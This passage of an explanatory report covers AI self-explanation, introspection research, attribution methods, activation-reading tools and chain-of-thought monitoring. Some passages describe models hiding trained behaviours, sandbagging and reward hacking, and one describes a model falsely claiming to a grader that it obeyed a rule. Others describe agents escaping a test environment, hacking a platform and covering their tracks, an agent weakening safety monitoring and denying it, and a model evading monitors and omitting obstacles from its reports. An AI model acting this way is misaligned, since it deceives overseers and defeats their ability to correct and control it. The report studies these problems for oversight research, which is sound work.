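where θ₀ is the original model's weights and τᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made. The adapter has to get the copy to put τᵢ into words. Shenoy and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the copies together, rewarding it when a copy described its own behaviour. A second stage of training taught it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. They could then attach it to models it had never seen.

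The main test used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting a country's interests, and trained not to admit it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. The best earlier tool for examining a model's internals reached 44 per cent.

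The adapter can help a model report its odd habits even when the model doesn't report their cause. One model had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its responses, which produced 52 such habits. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get a high score. An overseer would still have had to work out what connected the habits.

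The adapter also produces false reports. Two other models had learned to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. With the adapter attached, 33.0 per cent of their responses described some behaviour of this kind, but so did 15.8 per cent of responses from models that did not behave this way. If one model in ten were hiding its abilities, only about 19 per cent of such reports would come from a model that was doing so. The reports could help an investigator decide which models to examine first, but they are not enough to establish that a particular model is hiding its abilities.

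It is doubtful that this counts as a model observing itself. The adapter changes the model it is attached to, so the report comes from the two together. Unlike MYCIN's program, the adapter also describes only general tendencies and does not identify which of them determined a particular answer. It works less well on behaviours the model had before the adapter was trained. It revealed two behaviours in 22 and 26 per cent of responses when they were added after its training, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the original model already had them.

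### Does the model know more than an outsider?

If outsiders can predict a model as well as it can predict itself, they do not need its self-reports. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) argued that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained models to predict their own responses, and each model did this better than a different model trained on records of its behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues point out, as Binder's team had acknowledged, that a model could do this by privately computing its answer and then reporting some feature of it, such as whether it starts with a vowel. The model would then have privileged access to what it is about to say, but not to why it is about to say it.

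Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) found less evidence of privileged access. They asked models to make judgments about language. Atkinson and colleagues report that most of a model's apparent advantage in predicting itself came from similarity between models, since a closely related model predicted it about as well. In a second paper, Song's team proposed a stricter definition of introspection. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than any an outsider could produce with equal or less computation.

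Both sets of findings can be true. Binder trained his models for the task and asked about their next response, while Song tested what models could say about their knowledge of language. A model may have privileged access to some facts about itself and not others, or may gain it only after training. The main disagreement is over what "introspection" means. Binder's definition requires that the information come from inside the model, and Song's also requires that an outsider could not get it as easily.

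Concept injection meets Song's standard by design, since an outsider who reads the prompt cannot know that anyone has altered the activations. The model's reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment arguably fail it. The researchers estimated the weights from 50 choices with a simple statistical method, then graded the model's own account against those estimates. An outsider who can collect 50 choices from a model can do the same, and so has less need to ask the model how it chooses. Mayne and colleagues' finding that another model's explanations help almost as much as the model's own supports the same conclusion.

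Singh and colleagues found that one apparent case of privileged access was not real. Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown that models could learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh's team showed that a simple classifier could predict many of these labels from the words in the input alone. When the team used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

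### From injected thoughts to ordinary decisions

Lindsey cautions that injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in training or use. The prompt also tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20 per cent of runs without injection and 42 per cent of runs with it. Only 2 of the 50 injected runs suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In normal use, such an open question is likely to produce both false alarms and misses.

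One of Lindsey's experiments, which is closer to normal use, tested how a model judges whether it meant what it wrote. The experimenter inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it, and the model called it an accident. But if the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and explain why it had written it. So the model seems to check its earlier activations when it judges whether an output was its own. This check is easily fooled, since the model defended a word it had not chosen, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended a face they had not picked.

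Detecting a disturbance would not help April much, whom a biased program ranked too low. The bias is part of how the program normally works, so there is nothing unusual to detect. A report of learned weights would be more relevant, because it could show that the program uses a postcode or a college to rank applicants. Plunkett and colleagues' results suggest that such a report might be roughly right, but their models only had to rate five labelled attributes. A model that reads a whole application has to work out for itself which features influenced it. Herbert could still use its report to decide which factors to test.

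## Why might even a truthful explanation leave out most of the decision process?

Suppose Herbert's hiring program could introspect perfectly, so that everything in its report on a ranking was true. The report would still have to be short enough for him to read, so it would leave out nearly all the computation. Whether that matters depends on what he wants the report for.

### How much fits into 200 words?

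*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, as having 43 layers with 3,584 numbers each. For every token, the model therefore computes

43 × 3,584 = 154,112 activations

This count includes only one list of numbers per layer and leaves out the intermediate results inside the layers. At the usual 16 bits per number, one token takes about 2.5 million bits, and a 500-token prompt takes about 1.2 billion. These figures also exclude the model's weights. The larger Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion weights, according to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

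A 200-word explanation holds far less information. If its writer could choose each word freely from a vocabulary of 65,536, each word would carry 16 bits and the whole explanation 3,200. Real English carries less, because grammar and context make many words predictable. Even at the upper limit of 3,200 bits, the explanation could hold only about one in 770 of the bits for a single token, or one in 385,000 of those for the prompt.

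But the number of activations can overstate how much relevant information an explanation leaves out. The prompt and the weights determine all the activations, so anyone who has the model can recompute the 1.2 billion bits from 500 tokens of text. Neighbouring layers also repeat much of the same information, and a lot of it may concern grammar or layout. An explanation that omits most of this detail can still be useful, just as a thermometer reading is enough to decide whether to put on a coat even though it leaves out the motion of nearly every molecule in the room.

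Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured how much of one layer's list a text can hold. They trained one model to describe the list in fewer than 500 tokens and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. Their score was

*share recovered* = 1 − (*squared error of the rebuilt lists*) / (*squared error of always guessing the average list*)

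For three Claude models, a page of text captured 60 to 80% of the variation in one list of numbers. The missing part could still be what an overseer needs, since a small variation can have a large effect. A 500-token prompt in Gemma 2 9B produces 21,500 such lists, and describing them all at this length would take up to about ten million tokens.

### The right level for the purpose

An explanation doesn't need to describe everything to be useful. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* draws on an old debate in the philosophy of science. One tradition treats the full causal history of an event as the ideal explanation and anything shorter as partial. Pragmatists reply that whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking and why. Both sides can accept that a partial explanation may serve one purpose well and another badly.

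Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example of a useful short explanation. They asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function, randomNum(10, 2), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically by treating 10 as the upper limit. The script's author had named the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The explanation "the names misled the model" leaves out every activation, but a programmer can still see from it what to change.

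Suppose a lending program approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least three times the yearly repayments. It also has a hidden rule that rejects anyone born in a certain town, which affects one applicant in 10,000. An explanation that mentions only income correctly predicts the other 9,999 decisions. That is adequate for someone who wants to know how the next application will go, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to rule out discrimination. Yet the explanations given to those 9,999 applicants may all be true. The program checked their birthplace too, but the check didn't affect the decision, so there was no reason to mention it.

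Looking at more decisions helps only slowly. If the regulator examines *n* random cases, the chance of finding at least one that the hidden rule decided is

1 − 0.9999*ⁿ*

If a rule applies in one case in 10,000, the chance of seeing it apply at least once is about 10 per cent in 1,000 cases, and it takes about 30,000 cases to reach 95 per cent. To exclude a rule that rarely applies, the regulator needs to know what the whole program would do, including in cases that have not come up.

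### Explaining a program from outside

When a program stores no reasons, developers often explain it with a second, simpler program that approximates it, like the one Peters imagined for predictions of reoffending. Two common methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Both assign a number to each feature of the input.

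Suppose a credit program scores applicants by multiplying their income, in tens of thousands of euros, by their years in their current job. Maria earns 40,000 euros and has held her job for five years, so her score is 4 × 5 = 20.

LIME makes up many applicants who differ slightly from Maria, runs the program on each, and fits the straight-line formula that best matches the scores. If the variations spread evenly around her, the result is

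*score* ≈ 20 + 5 × (*income* − 4) + 4 × (*years* − 5)

An extra 10,000 euros would add about 5 points and an extra year about 4. The formula works well for people whose figures are close to Maria's, but not for those whose figures are far from hers. For someone with 80,000 euros and ten years, the formula gives 60, while the program gives 80. Mittelstadt describes such approximations as accurate for only part of the model, and a simpler one usually covers a smaller part.

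SHAP compares Maria with a baseline. In practice this is a sample of other cases, but here it is one typical applicant with 30,000 euros and two years, who scores 6. SHAP divides the 14-point difference between the two features. It changes the typical applicant into Maria one feature at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each change adds:

| Order | Income adds | Years add |
|---|---|---|
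| Income first | 8 − 6 = 2 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Years first | 20 − 15 = 5 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Average | 3.5 | 10.5 |

SHAP gives years three times as much credit as income, although LIME's formula has a larger number for income than for years. Both are right about what they measure. LIME describes how small changes to Maria's details would affect the result, and SHAP accounts for how she differs from a typical applicant. But a reader couldn't tell from either set of numbers that the program multiplies.

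### What an attribution cannot tell you

Maria may want to know whether earning more would raise her score, and people often use SHAP values to answer questions of this kind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers any method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. It is complete if the numbers add up to the difference from the baseline:

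Σ *attribution*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *average of f over the baseline*

It is linear if, whenever a program only adds up one function per feature, each feature gets the number it would get on its own.

Here is an example with one feature. Two programs score applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of 2:

| Income | 2 (baseline) | 3 | 4 (Maria) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
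| Program B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In both programs, Maria scores 2 points more than the baseline, so income gets an attribution of +2. A raise would help her under program A and hurt her under program B, but she cannot tell from the attribution which program she faces.

The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which the output might respond when one feature moves a little, such as rising or falling. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which is the case. Let specificity be the chance of being right when the first holds, and sensitivity the chance when the second holds, each for the least favourable program. Then

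*specificity* + *sensitivity* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the class of possible programs must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends further away. Moderately large neural networks meet the second condition.

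The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP fails on every trained network. Training might favour networks on which SHAP works. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The theorem also does not rule out correct explanations of linear models, which most methods provide, or reliable use of the gradient (the slope of the output at a single point) for very small changes.

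Anyone can still change the input and run the program again. Under assumptions about how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would show with over 90 per cent reliability whether a program is sensitive to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. For a single feature, their formula gives about five runs. Asking the lender to rerun her application with a higher income can give Maria a better answer than studying its SHAP values.

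The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took attributions near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. But attributions can also be near zero when positive and negative effects cancel out.

### Decisions without a compact cause

Sometimes a decision has no short list of causes to report. A lender might add up 1,000 small factors, each worth at most one point, and require 500 points to approve a loan. An applicant with 520 points would still pass if the lender removed any one factor, and naming the three largest would account for at most 3 of the 520 points. The explanation "many small things added up" would be true, but too vague for anyone to dispute.

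Language models can spread their computation in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Haiku used at least three paths to add two numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found signs that the model planned ahead to rhyme it with "rabbit". They then altered the activations at one token, in one layer, to try to make it plan for "mouse" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings made little sense, perhaps because the plan was spread over several tokens. The edit may also have been imprecise or in the wrong layer.

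Several accounts may also fit the same decision. If an applicant has both a low income and a record of missed payments, and either is enough for a rejection, changing only one will not alter the result, so a test that changes one factor at a time would detect neither factor's influence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a related point about activations. Many descriptions can be true of the same activations, including "the model is processing text", which is true of all activations. To be useful, a description must therefore rule something out as well as be true.

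Chance also makes decisions harder to explain. The names "max" and "min" made Gemma's error much more likely, but they do not explain why 4 of the 30 original responses avoided it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behaviours that seemed to have no stable cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. They found fewer behaviours with a concrete cause in more capable models.

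In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente's team, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number. The result depended on small details of the prompt and even on tiny numerical differences in the computation. The researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. It may be true that the model gave even numbers in the original runs to get the reward, but that does not explain why the behaviour disappeared when the hardware or settings changed.

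### Putting activations into words

Reading a model's internals directly might recover some of what its explanation leaves out. Circuit tracing, the method used to discover how Claude adds numbers, is slow and often gives no clear result, so researchers have trained language models to read the internals.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built models that answer questions about another model's activations:

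1. The researchers run the target model on a prompt and save some of its activations.
2. They add these activations to the oracle's own, at placeholder positions in its prompt.
3. They ask the oracle a question in plain English, such as "Is this statement true?"

The oracle learned from about a million examples whose answers the researchers already knew, because they came from the text itself. The tests were harder. In some, the target model had learned a secret that appeared nowhere in its prompt:

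| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the target hints at but never states | 21% | 4%, best earlier tool for reading internals |
| An instruction that the target received in code and keeps secret | 59% | 52%, best earlier tool for reading internals |
| Facts about invented people, three open models | about 14% | about 5%, untrained oracle |

An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got about 35 per cent of the invented facts right. These results are improvements, but an overseer who relied on the oracle to name the secret word would be wrong roughly 80 per cent of the time. The oracle also wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer when it has little evidence for one.

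A correct answer may not come from the model's reasoning either. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on one set of tests, a model that read only the text did at least as well as the methods that read activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The invented people are a better test in this respect because the prompt contained only a name.

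Fraser-Taliente's team described and rebuilt activations with a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. It receives no question from which it could infer an expected answer. It helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a probable Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

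### Testing the readings

These descriptions are explanations too, and a fluent one can be false. Fraser-Taliente's team found that they contained many false claims about the text the model had read. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history named a source the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true.

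Training rewards the describing model when the second model can rebuild the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this does not penalise false additions that leave the rebuilt activations unchanged. With longer training, Fraser-Taliente's team saw a roughly constant rate of false claims, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

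Denamganaï tested whether the rebuilding model could be used to tell true descriptions from false ones. In all 320 comparisons, a description of a conversation matched that conversation's activations better than a description of a different conversation did. But it matched them better than a copy of itself with one false claim inserted only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. This was a small test of one autoencoder, but the false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. Claims about a model's plans or intentions are probably harder to check.

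Karvonen and colleagues (2026) also applied to the readings the predictive test that Mayne and colleagues applied to self-explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming "max" and "min", and asked it to predict whether the change would alter Gemma's behaviour. In some runs Opus could also use an activation oracle, an autoencoder or a tool that lists labelled features. Over 1,294 cases, none of the three improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, they said so in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

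Similar tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to keep a secret, where the secret shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, and an overseer needs to know which part mattered. The activations may not contain that information in a readable form, or the tools may not extract it yet. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their results did not improve after early training, even though the autoencoder kept getting better at rebuilding activations.

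A model's activations can still contain information that the model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age, native language or historical period. It was usually more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the writer's text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

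Overseers can be more confident in a reading when a different method supports it. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it saw the tool's result. A circuit trace then found a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the problem, that outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool. Together, the two methods make a good case for this explanation, but an outsider could have guessed it without examining the model's internals. When Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, both named this cause as their first guess in all ten attempts.

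Claims about motive are harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small stored programs, in a script. It used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false. The autoencoder's output described the line as an attempt to mislead the grader. That would matter a great deal to an overseer, but reading the script can't confirm it, and the known error rates for such descriptions come from claims about text, not intentions.

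## Do explanations help the people and programs that oversee AI systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a secure test environment, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* (2026). Two independent organisations, Redwood Research and METR, investigated. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the investigation, wrote that it would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). The transcripts could help him without being a complete record of the agents' computation.

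### What a monitor gains from the chain of thought

People cannot read everything that AI agents write, so developers use monitors, usually other language models, to look for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well such monitors work, covering 24 test environments. In some, the researchers planted something, such as a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor had to identify which way the model had used. In the rest, the monitor had to determine something the researchers could measure separately, such as whether a coding agent had cheated.

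Each monitor saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. They did very badly on one test of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user. This fits Young's finding that models admit being influenced by social pressure less often than they admit using unauthorised information.

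OpenAI also tried asking the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint or done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the chain of thought behind a model's reply than when they saw only the reply. The models' reasoning evidently revealed more than their replies did. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News.

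### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI's metric, g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

*g-mean²* = *share of real cases caught* × *share of harmless cases cleared*

A monitor can be scored by multiplying the share of cheating runs it catches by the share of honest runs it clears. The result is the square of the score that Hase and Potts used. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating runs and clears 90 per cent of the honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest runs, and one that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.25.

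Tests with hints need a correction, because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Researchers cannot tell which individual runs the hint influenced, but they can compare how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The hint must have caused at least this share of the hinted answers:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

The study of looped models by Wang and colleagues adopts a score that uses this ratio from an earlier benchmark, MonitorBench:

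*score* = the smaller of 1 and (*share of hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint*) / *R*

For example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 24 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it. Then *R* is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. If the monitor attributes 12 of the 24 answers to the hint, it scores 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, which means it detected two-thirds of the influence it could fairly be expected to find.

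The calculation goes wrong when a hint has no real effect. Chance alone will make about half of such hints look slightly effective, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that was not there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this error had misled the researchers about the effects of training. In one test, a hint encouraged the model to do badly on purpose. Late in a large training run, the hint mostly stopped working, and many of the remaining wrong answers were not the ones it suggested, which made monitorability seem to fall. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a hint had an effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. After about step 600 of training, too few questions qualified under this rule to report a score.

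Guan and colleagues also explain why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. This works for knowledge that the model and monitor share, but the monitor has no way to fill in a hidden preference for one kind of job applicant.

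### Does monitoring get harder as models improve?

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Chen found that a model's unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than its faithful ones. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI varied how much its models reasoned, whereas Chen compared chains that mentioned a hint with chains that did not.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. A developer who made this swap would use more computation and might lose a little ability, a trade-off that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce it.

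Nine months later, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even monitors that could see everything did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

One possible reason is that Astra has much more control over what it writes. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to change how the model reasoned in writing. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's earlier reassurance that models struggle to control their chains of thought therefore no longer holds for its strongest models. Astra also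 sometimes wrote less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no chain of thought at all and only sent commands to its tools. A monitor could still examine those commands, but couldn't compare them with a stated intention.

OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. Across OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious misconduct warnings, according to Financial Express. This is encouraging, but fewer warnings are harder to interpret when the model is also harder to monitor. According to CNA, Astra cannot yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems, which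 is what Emmons and colleagues would predict for reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer.

The trend continued in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI also found it more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz expects that chain-of-thought monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters most, but he accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but it is also investigating monitors that read activations.

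### When the monitor is the weak point

A chain of thought can contain the relevant information and still not help a monitor that lacks the expertise to judge it. Li and colleagues found such a case when they had DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, look for vulnerabilities in code. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, DeepSeek-14B's answer and even the reference answer.

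On 59 test cases, the jury's verdict matched the human verdict 25 times (an accuracy of 0.42). A program that always answered "correct" would have matched the human verdict 31 times (0.53). Across this model and two larger ones, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers required it to quote evidence from the code, it instead called almost nothing correct.

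In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory to copy it. This is false. A null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first one, so the copy fits. All the jurors accepted the explanation, but two human experts rejected it.

Li and colleagues gave a second expert exactly what the jury had seen and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.56, while the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15, so the jury's low score does not mean that the task was impossible. The low score also does not show that the model's stated reasoning was unfaithful. Altering one direction in the model's activations, associated with identifying a vulnerability,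 changed its verdict in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that something related to the stated reasoning influenced the answers.

The sample is small, and the jury got only six fewer cases right than a program that always says "correct". That gap is too small to show that the jury is worse, though the results clearly don't show that it is better. The researchers had also selected test cases in which monitor errors were overrepresented, so the jury might do better on typical code. In a simpler test of whether each analysis was correct, it scored 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

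Their second study had the opposite result. They told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option, and asked GPT-5.4 to identify which answers the professor's opinion had changed. GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases. However, it also had the answer key, and in this set the model had given the professor's option in every changed case and the correct option in all the others. GPT-5.4 could therefore have scored 22 out of 22 by checking only whether each final answer was correct.

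Most of the chains of thought mentioned the professor, so the monitor may have used them. But the test cannot show that it needed them, because it did not compare monitors with and without the chain of thought, as OpenAI did. Even a perfect score on 22 cases is consistent with a true accuracy of about 85 per cent.

### Do people reject wrong answers?

A person who reads an explanation may have less expertise than the jury and no reference answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested 125 people in this position, all of whom had finished secondary school. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges and were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct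 judgment.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25, which saw different explanations:

| Shown with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
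| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. But in their study, the chain of thought did give people some information, since those who saw it accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and only the group that saw arguments for both sides accepted fewer than half. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the roughly 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation could easily be due to chance.

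The participants were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When they said a chain of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, and 55.8 per cent of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6 per cent of the answers, and 66.7 per cent of their judgments were correct. Perhaps a confusing chain of thought was a sign of a wrong answer.

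People also rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that argument after seeing the answer. People found the argument the best guide to how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer, even though it could not have been an account of that process.

Agreement with a conclusion can also make people less critical of the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of thought, some containing errors the researchers had introduced. Agreement with the model's conclusion influenced participants' trust more than anything else did, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those with more agreement and trust also found fewer errors. Participants rarely noticed missing steps, perhaps because readers fill in missing premises themselves. Omissions like those often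 found in the hint experiments are therefore particularly hard for an overseer to catch.

### Formats that people like

Developers often try to make reasoning easier to follow by organising it into plans or smaller problems. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats in a study with 50 people recruited from university classes. All the reasoning came from GPT-5 and reached the correct answer, but the researchers had inserted one error into some of it. Participants had to say whether there was an error and, if so, where.

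| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

Readers had much more trouble locating errors in the most popular format than in plain reasoning. A convincing plan may lead readers to check the steps less carefully, or errors may be harder to find because readers have to compare each step with the plan as well as the problem. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, because the formats also differed in wording and detail.

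Lim and colleagues also emphasise the false alarms, but this evidence is weak. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the gap between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent probably comes from about three people. The people who favoured smaller problems for finding errors were also nearly right, since readers located 90.5 per cent of the errors in that format.

### When explanations do help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The model alone got 60 per cent of the questions right. People who saw only its predictions did worse than the model, at 48.5 per cent. Accuracy rose to 72.5 per cent with explanations written by a language model, and to 55.5 per cent with explanations written by experts.

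The explanations written by a language model also helped people correct the model. When its prediction was wrong, people who saw only the prediction corrected it 27.5 per cent of the time. The explanations raised this share more than any other kind of help did, but it remained below 50 per cent, so people still followed most of the bad advice. With the explanations, people could therefore use good advice and reject bad advice more often.

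Showing people the model's probabilities did not have this effect. They recovered from wrong predictions more often, 35.0 per cent of the time, but their agreement with right predictions fell from 62.5 to 55.0 per cent. Their overall accuracy was 47.0 per cent. Seeing the probabilities seems to have made them more sceptical in general without helping them tell which predictions to doubt.

The LSAT gives readers most of what they need to check an argument, while a physics problem may require knowledge they do not have. This probably explains much of the difference between the LSAT study and the exam-problem study. It also fits two earlier papers that Lim and colleagues cite. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people verify answers only when it takes little enough effort.

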